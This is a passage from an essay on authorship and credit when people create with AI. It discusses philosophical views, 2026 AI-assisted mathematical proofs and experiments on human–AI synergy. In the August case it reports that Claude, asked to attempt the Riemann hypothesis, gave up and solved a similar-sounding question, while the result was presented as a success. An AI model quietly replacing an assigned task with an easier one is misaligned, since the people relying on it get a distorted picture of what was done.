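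*Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) imagines two professors. Smith gives a junior colleague a thesis, a rough structure and some references, criticises his draft and checks the revision. Jones does the same with a language model. Under the rules that many medical journals use, Smith is an author even though she wrote none of the text. Jones has contributed just as much, so she must be an author too. If she isn't, many senior researchers shouldn't be listed as authors on their papers either.

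The argument works for Jones because research papers mainly matter for their ideas and evidence. Hurshman and colleagues note that it may not carry over to fiction and poetry, where finding the words and images is one of the author's main tasks. They also exclude from authorship users who don't review the text critically. In BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), an editor of the journal *Bioethics* describes people who submit two or three article-length manuscripts a week on a wide range of topics. These people are unlikely to check each manuscript as carefully as Jones does.

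Critics often treat a film's director as its author, even if the director didn't write, photograph or act in it, because the director decides how everyone's work fits together. The credits still name the screenwriter. Similarly, the nurse can claim the shape of her story without claiming its sentences. But a screenwriter has usually finished a script before the director starts, while the nurse's decisions influenced each new draft.

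The artist Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings and had other people draw them. "The idea becomes a machine that makes the art," he wrote in 1967. The philosophy blog Aesthetics for Birds argues that if a minimalist artwork can succeed because of its concept, then the conceptual work behind a prompt should count too. It should count when people value the concept. Viewers of a LeWitt appreciate the instructions as well as the lines, and he accepted in advance that different people would draw them differently. The nephew could exhibit his prompt on the same terms, but the work he authored would then be one sentence long, and the 2,000 words would be an example of what it can produce.

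Someone who commissions an altarpiece may specify its subject, its size and the saints who must appear, and may send back several sketches, but he still isn't the painter. He judges whether the picture serves his purpose, while the painter works out how to make it do so.

Cao separates handing over the execution of a work from handing over judgement, and treats only the second as a threat to authorship. This is nearly right, but even a patron who commissions a picture keeps some judgement, since he can refuse it. More accurately, direction stops being authorship when the person only accepts or rejects the result and no longer decides what matters most in that kind of work. In a research paper, that is the argument and the evidence. In most stories it includes the plot, the order of events and the point of view, and in a poem it includes almost every word.

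By this standard the nurse is the author of her story, though less fully than if she had written the sentences herself. If she had directed a sonnet in the same way, she would have been much closer to a patron. Her nephew is a patron in either case. The boundary between author and patron is vague for someone like Coral Hart, who plans her romances and leaves the drafting to AI. How much of an author she is depends partly on whether people read her books for the plot or the prose.

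### Answering for a text

Some argue, without settling these questions, that the author of a work must be able to defend it, correct it, withdraw it and bear the consequences. On this view, the user is the author because the user can do this and a model can't. Cao holds that authorship requires a human in this position, whatever else contributed to the work. The requirement is especially strong outside fiction, where *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) adds responsibility to labour and originality as a criterion of authorship. It cites the American journalists' code of ethics, under which journalists should take responsibility for the accuracy of their work. Scholarly journals refuse to list models as authors on similar grounds.

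Readers who found a mistake in a text credited to a model would have nobody to question, which is a good reason to keep the model's name off the title page. But that doesn't show that the user wrote the text, because people can be responsible for texts they didn't write. An editor answers for an unsigned article in her newspaper, and a politician answers for a ghostwritten memoir. If the memoir defames someone, it is a poor excuse for the politician to say he didn't write it, even though that may well be true.

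Matějková and Ircing find a different fault with comparing models to ghostwriters. A ghostwriter gives up credit for a fee, while most of the people whose writing trained the models were not paid and never gave permission. That difference matters for fairness, but the comparison still shows that someone can take full responsibility for a book without having written it.

A person can make a work without answering for it. A four-year-old can't justify her drawing, but it is still hers, and whoever composed *Beowulf* has never answered questions about it. The poet could have answered them, but so could other people of the time who didn't compose the poem, so that ability isn't enough to make someone its author.

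A scientific paper may have no author who can answer for all of it. Hurshman and colleagues mention one with more than 15,000 authors and report Neil Levy's argument that, when so many people divide the work, each can't reasonably be expected to answer for everything. They suggest that some human must still answer for each part. Since the model can't answer for its part, Jones has to vouch for all of it, and in that respect she may be more of an author than Smith.

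They also suggest that Jones gives the model's sentences her intention by reading them and accepting them as what she wants to say. That explains how the paper can express her views. But people who sign a petition also mean what it says, and most of them didn't help write it. Jones is the paper's author because of her thesis, structure and corrections, and readers know from her signature whom to blame if the paper is wrong.

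### Full blame and partial credit

In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, the philosophers Danaher and Nyholm (2020) judge an achievement by four things: how valuable the result is, how far it came from the person's own contribution rather than luck, how much she put into it, and whether she acted voluntarily. A lottery winner causes her own wealth by buying a ticket, but she hasn't achieved it. They argue that automation often weakens people's contribution and reduces what they put in. The loss is smaller when a person supervises the machine, but she still achieves less if it finds solutions she didn't foresee and can't follow. They call the result an "achievement gap", in which nobody deserves praise for a good outcome, the counterpart of the better-known "responsibility gap", in which nobody deserves blame for a bad one.

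Ease alone doesn't create such a gap. Danaher and Nyholm note that a Mozart opera is no less of an achievement if he found it easier to write than a lesser composer would have, and that nobody earns more praise by making a task needlessly hard. So finishing in an afternoon hardly counts against the nurse. It counts more against her that the posted letter, which may be the best thing in the story, was luck from her point of view. But she recognised its value and rebuilt the story around it, and that is her achievement.

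*Workplace automation without achievement gaps* shares the concern about meaningful work but argues that the claim about gaps rests on several conceptual ambiguities. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, identifies one such ambiguity, between the claim that automation may open some gaps and the stronger claim that it leaves people with fewer chances of achievement overall. The weaker claim is plausible for co-creation, since the nurse would have achieved more by writing the same story alone. But without a model she might have written nothing, so the stronger claim doesn't follow. Cao makes the related point that a model can supply technique to people who have observed life closely but can't paint.

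If users achieve less but remain just as responsible, they will get all the blame for bad results and only some of the credit for good ones. Porsdam Mann and others described this "credit-blame asymmetry" in 2023. According to Cao, it arises because a human usually decides to publish the output, which makes her easy to blame, while the public and institutions credit the system with some of its merits. Surveys can test whether people judge this way. Cao thinks users are at a disadvantage in both credit and blame, and wants a clear standard of authorship to protect them.

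It can be fair to blame a user fully for a model's mistakes but give them only partial credit for its successes, because blame depends on what the user should have checked and credit depends on what they contributed. Suppose a lawyer files a brief that a model drafted. If the brief cites cases that don't exist, she deserves full blame, because checking them was her job. If it wins with an argument she would never have found, she deserves credit for seeing that the argument was good, but not for thinking of it. This unequal treatment becomes unfair only when people blame a user for a fault that no reasonable check would have revealed.

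Official records can distort credit in the opposite direction. Smith shares her paper with Charlie, who is listed as first author because he wrote the draft. Jones did the same work as Smith but is listed as sole author because a model wrote her draft. She therefore looks more accomplished than Smith because she didn't employ a junior colleague. Hurshman and colleagues consider this a practical reason for listing the model as an author, though they don't commit to any policy.

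## Who did what in the mathematical proofs of 2026

In real cases, unlike the invented one about the nurse, someone has to use records and testimony to work out who decided what. Mathematics is a good field for this because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so only the division of the work is left to argue about.

The share of the work that people did varied widely across three results from the second half of 2026. To compare them, we need to know who chose the problem, who found a route to the solution, who had the decisive idea and who checked the result.

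### A bound that nobody asked for

Two of the results concern the Riemann zeta function. When s is greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The points where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Some of these zeros are easy to find. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have a real part of 1/2 and so lie on a single vertical line. While this remained unproved, mathematicians tried to show that at least a certain share of these other zeros lie on the line, and they eventually reached 41.6 percent.

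In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. He left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, further runs of the model working on parts of the task. His other messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

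Anthropic also reports what the subagents did. Two developed the key ideas and 13 others fed ideas to them. Another 30 tried to come up with something new and failed. A further 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. Subagents also looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it.

The decisive idea was to combine recent work on the spacing of the zeros with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. In Claude's set-up, roughly speaking, zeros on the line contribute positive quantities and zeros off it contribute negative ones. An elementary inequality gives the flavour of the next step. If a list of numbers has a positive sum, then

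number of positive entries ≥ (sum of the entries)² / (sum of their squares)

The numbers 2, 2, 2 and −1 add up to 5, and their squares add up to 13. Someone who knew only these two totals could work out that at least 25/13 of the numbers, or about 1.92, are positive, which means at least two. Claude's argument likewise gets a minimum share of zeros on the line from overall quantities that specialists already knew how to compute. In Boden's terms this was combinational creativity, because it combined familiar parts in a new way.

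People then checked the result. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof and wrote a shorter version for experts, and two outside specialists examined the paper. Another Anthropic employee worked with Claude to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Sumner chose the Riemann hypothesis, but Scientific American reported that Claude quickly gave up on it and turned to a similar-sounding question, which it solved. The idea and the approach came from the model and the papers it drew on. Sumner's most important decision was to continue after 650 failures, and without it there would probably have been no result. Anthropic thinks his encouragement helped because Claude was at first sceptical that it could make progress. But the company used similar encouragement when Claude disproved the Jacobian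 conjecture, a problem in a different part of mathematics, so the encouragement can't have contained much information about either problem.

### Ten thousand agents and a moving fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν measures how thick the fluid is, and f is any outside force, such as stirring. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), released on September 8, proved that it can. The company credited the proof to "an internal OpenAI system" and published it as a paper and in Lean.

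TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* gives the company's figures of 10,000 agents and 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked for a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century. This total measures effort but doesn't show who found the route to the solution, because the agents could have been following a plan that a person gave them.

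Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was collaborating privately with Alpöge on the same problem. He says OpenAI first told them that the system had needed very little human input and had been given only the problem statement. In later calls with the company, he says, he learned that a whole team had been involved, that it had started on the version of the problem with no outside force, and that it had first given the model easier problems, including one about fluids with no viscosity.

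The force matters because the official problem lets anyone trying to prove that a flow can break down choose a smooth force f to act on the fluid. Buckmaster credits this approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing breakdowns with rougher forces. Buckmaster and Alpöge used several language models to extend that work to smooth forces, and by mid-August they had succeeded for the equations without viscosity. Buckmaster doubts that a model would find this approach within days of reading the problem, and he says OpenAI began only after hearing about his project. He also says that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, didn't know what its model had done and was accusing nobody.

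If he is right about the team, OpenAI's staff did much more than Sumner. They chose the problem and prepared the model with easier ones, as a supervisor might do for a student. The switch from the unforced version to the forced one may have been the most important decision in the project, and Buckmaster's account leaves open whether a person or an agent made it. De Toffoli and Duede say in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the announcement set off a heated dispute about what people and AI had each contributed. The dispute is unsurprising, since the main accounts come from a company and its competitors.

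### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In a four-page note, he explained how they had done it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the note.

Alpöge chose the problem long before language models could help with it. As a student he planned to attempt it decades later, so he tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. He also claims credit for much of the approach. He had noticed two very different ideas working together in a simplified "toy" setting, and writes, "I guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting". After that, he says, Claude began to leave him in awe.

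His timeline runs for 41 days, from October 6 to November 16. It starts with a result that OpenAI had just released, which Alpöge recognised as related to a method named after the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. The work therefore also drew partly on another company's AI.

Stepanov's method is a way to prove that an equation has few solutions in certain finite number systems. The mathematician builds a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution, just as (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. The number of times is called the zero's multiplicity. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros when we count each one by its multiplicity, so if every solution counts at least m times, there are at most d/m solutions. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 with multiplicity 10 at each solution allows at most 100 solutions.

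The ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. They applied these lifts in a chain, using each one in place of one extra unit of multiplicity. Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or about 1,000 for the primes up to a million.

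Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, though he added, "And yet, what else could it be?" It may have seemed obvious afterwards. √X was a natural number to try because the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain weighted count of the primes up to X never differs from X by much more than √X.

In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) reads Alpöge's note as crediting Claude with the decisive idea of using a chain at all. Alpöge words it more carefully, saying that ideas from the toy setting "led us to examine" chains of lifts and crediting Claude alone only with the length. But he presents the length as one example among tens, and he says plainly that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He has little mastery of some of the mathematics used in that last stage. Maier reports that nobody, including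 Alpöge, could explain the proof from start to finish when it came out.

Alpöge chose the problem and, by his own account, most of the direction. Some of the decisive ideas were Claude's, and others seem to have come from their exchanges. Claude did most of the technical work towards the end, and Alpöge can't have judged every step of it himself.

### What the checking settled

A prose version that Alpöge drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. He released the proof only in Lean, as about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. Maier notes that the code contains no comments.

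The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. Volunteers compiled the whole proof, confirmed with two separate tools that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and ran it through several independently written checkers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a further check of 1,484,729 definitions and theorems, which found no errors. He used Claude to run it, but the check isn't circular, because the checkers are ordinary programs that apply fixed logical rules.

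The length of the proof is a poor guide to anyone's contribution, as is the word count of Marche's novella. On November 25, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

Checking a proof also can't show who had the ideas. After checking the same files, the Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "Alpöge's proof" and congratulate him without mentioning Claude, while Rubinstein names both.

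De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs of 2026 give them no insight. Their objection affects the division of labour, because explaining a proof is also mathematical work. It doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. Alpöge and Furman did some of the explaining for the August bound, but most of it was still to be done for the Riemann hypothesis in late November. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with Claude and two other AI systems, relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Whoever explains why the proof works will add something that Alpöge and Claude did not supply in November.

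### Could Claude have done it without him?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, thinks Claude could not have produced the proof alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) describes a brilliant mathematician driving a deeply collaborative process, and points out that Alpöge didn't just type in "Solve Riemann" and wait. He quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said Alpöge had made the right choices at the right time. He also mentions the people who built Mathlib over many years, without whom Claude would have had much less to build on.

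Others describe the event differently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Alpöge said he had "gotten Anthropic models to prove" the hypothesis, which credits the models with the proof (Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* is closer to Marcus and says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Mowshowitz asks how much Alpöge mattered. Persiflage, a number theorist who blogs under that pen name, doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but suspects some of both (Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*).

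Marcus is right that Alpöge guided the work, since the note says so repeatedly, but this doesn't show that Claude needed the guidance. A passenger can give directions to a taxi driver who already knows the way. Marcus also compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he calls an amazing use of brute force. This comparison conflicts with the rest of his argument, because a proof that depended more on brute force would have depended less on Alpöge's instincts.

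The August case is better evidence for Marcus. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis without an expert, then succeeded with one three months later. But Sumner gave Claude two sessions, while Alpöge worked with it for about six weeks. Alpöge could also build on results that OpenAI released in October, and he may have had a stronger version of Claude. We can't tell which of these differences mattered.

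Expert opinion on what current AI could not have done isn't much help either, because forecasters had badly underestimated even what AI could do with human help. According to Mowshowitz, the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035, and one forecast by Claude put the chance of success within a 40-day period at 0.05 percent. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

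A rerun would be better evidence. Anthropic could take the version of Claude that Alpöge used, cut it off from everything published after October 6, and give it the same computing power and the same six weeks. The person in charge would send only encouragement, as Sumner did. Models trained after November would be useless for this, since their training text may contain the proof.

One success would refute Marcus, but one failure would prove much less because a model's output varies from run to run. If Claude alone had a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt, a single rerun would fail 80 percent of the time, and five reruns would all fail about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Anthropic would need 14 failures, with no successes, before the probability of that result fell below 5 percent. Each attempt would take six weeks and could be very expensive.

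A variation with a different number theorist guiding the model would test whether Claude needed Alpöge or just someone who knew the field. In another, Claude would continue alone from the record of Alpöge's work up to a certain date, such as October 19. If it succeeded from that point but not from an earlier one, we would know roughly when his direction stopped being necessary.

Even then, we would know only whether Alpöge's help was necessary, not what he contributed. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo has a draft of more than 900 pages that attempts to prove the hypothesis without AI. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself considers it far from ready and says it has a number of problems. If Masullo fixes them, we will know that a person could prove the hypothesis unaided, but that would not mean Claude contributed nothing to Alpöge's proof. Likewise, even if a rerun showed that Claude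 could have managed without Alpöge, he would still have steered the search in November.

If neither the human nor the AI could have produced a proof alone, we can't divide the credit by asking how much of the proof would be lost without each of them. Removing either one would leave no proof, so each would seem to deserve all the credit.

### A discoverer who did no mathematics

The August case is a serious problem for the tool view. On that view, the user is the sole maker, so Sumner discovered that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros lie on the line. But he isn't a mathematician, and Anthropic's account doesn't attribute any mathematical idea to him. He didn't ask for this result either, whereas even the nurse's nephew asked for his story.

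Marche selected the line about fog, but Sumner did not select the result. The subagents did most of the selecting by deciding which ideas to pursue and testing the result before any mathematician examined it. By then, Alpöge and Furman were in much the same position as journal referees.

Crediting the engineers who built Claude, or the mathematicians whose papers it combined, doesn't support the tool view either, because neither group was using Claude.

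Perhaps we should call Sumner the discoverer only in a weak sense, as the person who was there when the result appeared. Astronomers face a similar choice with automated telescopes, and have named many comets after the survey that first recorded them, such as ATLAS, rather than after whoever was on duty. A defender of the tool view might prefer to say that nobody discovered the bound. That fits the agency requirement, but it means Sumner didn't discover it.

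The tool view fits the November work better. Alpöge knew what he was looking for and recognised promising ideas, much like Engelbart's architect. The view fits the later stages less well, because Claude was then working in areas that Alpöge hadn't mastered.

### Answers to an expert's questions

The agent view fits the August case easily, but the November case shows that we can conclude little from the fact that a model contributed something. Claude suggested the length of the chain, but a length was needed only because Alpöge had steered the search towards an argument like Stepanov's.

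This kind of steering can help a great deal without containing any part of the solution. If a proof is a path with ten forks, and only one of the ten branches at each fork leads anywhere, there are ten billion possible paths. An expert who knows the right branch at the first three forks cuts the search by a factor of a thousand, to ten million paths, but the model still has to choose correctly at the other seven. If we described only the expert's choices or only the model's, we would credit just one of them with finding the proof.

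Real proofs don't come with numbered forks, but the example explains why Aaronson and Marcus can both sound right. It also shows that a modest version of the agent view is still defensible. A doctoral student who solves a problem set by her supervisor makes a contribution of her own, as Claude did when it proposed √X. But the agent view can't justify the claim that Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and Alpöge merely operated it.

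Alpöge's note also gives some support to the joint view. He often writes "we", and he had Claude search for the material to reconstruct the timeline. He says that where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense. He seems less able than Marche to say where each idea came from. But someone can lose track of who said what even when the contributions haven't merged. A complete record of the exchanges might still separate them, as the log does for the ship's crew.

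### What the companies leave out

Companies that sell language models supplied most of what we know about these cases, and they decide which cases we hear about. Anthropic disclosed the 650 ideas that failed before the August result, which is more than many human mathematicians would do. It didn't say how many other famous problems its staff had tried with the same kind of encouragement. Suppose a company attempts 200 problems and publishes only the three in which its model needed the least help. Even if everything it says about those three is true, readers would underestimate how much help the model usually needs.

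These companies have a commercial reason to make the human part look small. Maier points out that the Riemann announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Alpöge anticipated the suspicion and rejected it, saying he had decided by himself that he couldn't wait any longer. Even if we accept this, his testimony is unusual because the collaborator he praised was his employer's product. We normally trust a scientist more when he gives most of the praise to a collaborator, because he is giving up credit of his own.

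Buckmaster isn't a neutral witness either, because OpenAI's proof competed with his. According to Williams, Buckmaster and Alpöge later announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

First accounts can also be incomplete. Within three days, Anthropic published a revised version of Claude's August paper with more historical context. The company's updated post names another mathematician, Aryan, whose earlier work the result draws on. Readers of the original post would have had a slightly wrong idea of where the route came from. If Buckmaster is right, the first description he heard of OpenAI's work left out a whole team.

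Readers can't tell from a paper's byline who did what in a proof, because each company has its own policy on whom to name. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has been signing its mathematical papers with the company's name and Anthropic has been listing Claude as the author, while Google DeepMind still names its researchers.

Transcripts are much better evidence. Anthropic has published detailed ones for the August result, so outsiders can look for any mathematics in Sumner's messages and check whether the two subagents had the key ideas. For the Riemann proof, Alpöge released uncommented code and a four-page note, and neither shows who proposed what on a given day. Even a perfect transcript of a success gives no information about unpublished attempts. To learn how much an expert usually adds, researchers have to choose the problems before anyone knows which ones the model can solve, and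 give some of them to the model alone.

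## Experiments and measures of what the person and the model each add

Experimenters can set the same small task hundreds of times and decide beforehand who gets help from a model, whereas nobody can rerun a famous proof without the mathematician. The tasks are mostly very short stories, quiz questions and research ideas. They are much simpler than the Riemann hypothesis, but they let us see what the model does without a person guiding it.

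### Three groups and blind judges

To measure what the person and the model each add, researchers compare people working alone, a model working alone, and people working with the model. They assign participants at random so that the groups start out about equally able, and judges score the results without knowing who or what produced them.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives an example that shows why all three groups are necessary. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time on their own. An AI system was right 73 percent of the time, and people who saw its advice were right 69 percent of the time. If the experimenters hadn't tested the system alone, they could have reported that its advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but not that people with the advice were four points less accurate than the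 system. With photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the system alone scored 73 percent, and the two together scored 90 percent.

Vaccaro and colleagues call it "augmentation" when a person and an AI together do better than people alone, and "synergy" when they do better than both people alone and AI alone. Augmentation shows that the AI improved the result, but only a gain over AI alone shows that the person improved it too.

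Some researchers use a language model as the judge because human judges are expensive, but this is risky. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers blindly rated stories by people and by a model on 11 qualities and found them largely indistinguishable. Only authenticity and elaboration differed significantly, both in the model's favour. An AI judge, also rating the stories blind, consistently preferred the model's and gave every one of them a perfect score for originality.

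Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures an average effect, such as a half-point improvement in stories from adding a person. It can't show which parts of a particular story the person contributed.

### Better stories that were more alike

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some had no help, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and others could ask for up to five. There was no group in which the model wrote stories alone. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

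Access to five ideas raised the stories' novelty by 8.1 percent and their usefulness by 9.0 percent. With one idea, the gains were 5.4 and 3.7 percent. Usefulness here meant how well a story suited its readers and how publishable it seemed. The writers had first taken a short creativity test, listing ten words as different from one another as possible. Those with low scores gained most from the ideas, while those with the highest scores gained almost nothing.

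Doshi and Hauser measured variety by using a program to turn each story into a list of numbers, with similar content producing similar lists. Stories by writers with access to GPT-4's ideas were closer to the average story in their group than unaided stories were to the average in theirs. The increase in similarity was about a tenth of the range of scores among the unaided stories. They compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer is better off with the model but readers get a narrower range of stories.

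The aided stories were also about 5 percent more similar to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided stories were. This is the experiment's best evidence about who contributed what, because the extra similarity reflects the model's influence on the text. But GPT-4 never wrote a whole story, so we can't tell what the writers added beyond what it could have done alone.

### When the pair does worse than the model

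The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, all with the three groups. To combine results as different as diagnoses and drawings, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the pairs − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If it is 10 points on a test, a g of 0.5 means the pairs scored 5 points higher.

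Across 370 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The results varied widely. The pair did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), as in identifying birds, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54), as in spotting fake hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

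About 85 percent of the comparisons involved choosing among set options, and the pairs did worse on these (g = −0.27). Only 34 comparisons involved creating something, such as a text or an image. For these, g was 0.19, which suggests synergy but is also compatible with no effect.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. The results were much the same. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because fewer than one in ten also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks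 to −0.20 when unusual experiments are left out. The gain over people alone may be overstated, since smaller experiments tended to report larger gains.

Comparing the pairs with the better of the two is slightly biased against the pairs. Even if people and the model are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead, and the pairs are compared with that higher score. With 50 results in each group, this bias is about 0.08 on the same scale, so it can't explain a gap of −0.35 unless the groups were very small.

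Vaccaro and colleagues also found that pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. They warn that this doesn't show the division of labour caused the improvement, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

A person and a model can do better together than either does alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5 percent of the time, GPT-4o 71 percent and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, 39 percent. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 points and working with Llama raised them by 16, enough in each case for the pair to outscore both the person and the model working alone. People worked alone first, so practice could have helped them, but a further analysis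 that allowed for learning and fatigue suggests that practice doesn't explain the gain.

People also improved on questions that the model couldn't answer alone, so they weren't just copying it. Riedl and Weidmann ran the same analysis on an older experiment in which 1,621 people received written advice from an AI but couldn't talk to it. Those people did worse with the advice than without it on every question that the AI got wrong, so conversation seems to explain the different results.

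This is real synergy, but it doesn't establish the joint view. Suppose a person is right on 55.5 percent of questions and a model on 71 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least one of them will be right on 1 − (0.445 × 0.29), or about 87 percent, of the questions. A pair that picked the right answer whenever either of them had it would score about 87 percent without finding any answer that neither had alone. Riedl and Weidmann deliberately count good decisions about whose answer to use as synergy. These decisions require two separate answers, so they aren't evidence that the contributions have merged.

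The results suggest that working with a model is a skill of its own. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38 percent of the variation in people's ability to work with AI is unrelated to how well they do alone. People who were better at working out what information the model had got more from it, but were no better at solving problems by themselves. So a user can contribute to the result even if she couldn't have answered the question alone.

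### Research ideas before and after anyone tried them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared people's and a program's ideas for research on language models. They recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each and had a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same topics. A person chose a third set from the program's ideas. They used a model to rewrite all the ideas in one style, so that reviewers couldn't tell from the prose who had written them. Seventy-nine researchers then scored the ideas, 49 from each set, on a scale of 1 to 10.

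| Source of the ideas | Novelty | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 4.84 | 4.68 |
| Model, with the model choosing | 5.64 | 4.85 |
| Model, with a person choosing | 5.81 | 5.34 |

The model's ideas seemed significantly more novel than the researchers' ideas. Most of the researchers had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43 percent of their past ideas, so the comparison was with their ordinary work.

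The last two rows come close to measuring what selection adds, which matters for the tool view. Choosing by hand raised novelty by 0.17 points and the overall score by 0.49. The person chose better ideas, but nearly all the extra novelty was already in what the model produced. This evidence is weak because only one person did the choosing, and he helped run the study. Si and colleagues also tested each set of AI ideas only against the researchers' ideas, so the difference between the two AI sets could be chance.

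The program generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were not near-duplicates. Asking for more ideas mostly produced repeats.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 other researchers carried out the ideas. Each received one at random, either a researcher's or the model's, and spent about 100 hours running experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects. The overall score fell from 5.38 to 3.41 for the model's ideas and from 4.60 to 3.97 for the researchers' ideas. The excitement score fell from 5.65 to 3.90 for the model's ideas and stayed at about 4.4 for the researchers' ideas. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more on every measure. The model's ideas also ended up with lower overall scores than the researchers' ideas, but with 43 projects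 that reversal could be due to chance.

The follow-up gives reason for caution about every experiment in which judges read a proposal and imagine how it would turn out, because the model's ideas looked more promising than they proved to be. But Si and colleagues forbade the researchers to change the central method of an idea. That made the comparison fair, but in ordinary work a researcher who found a flaw in a model's idea would try to repair it, and the repair would be part of her contribution.

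Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now a very old model, so these scores are weak evidence about the ideas that current models produce, but the problem with judging untested ideas remains.

### Who plans and who writes

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment on stories. The experiment divided the writing of a story into a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. Each stage went to a different contributor, who saw only the previous stage's work. People did every stage of some stories, GPT-4 Turbo did every stage of others, and in the rest people took one role and the model took the others. Together, 333 people and the model produced 427 versions of stories, which 227 other people rated blind.

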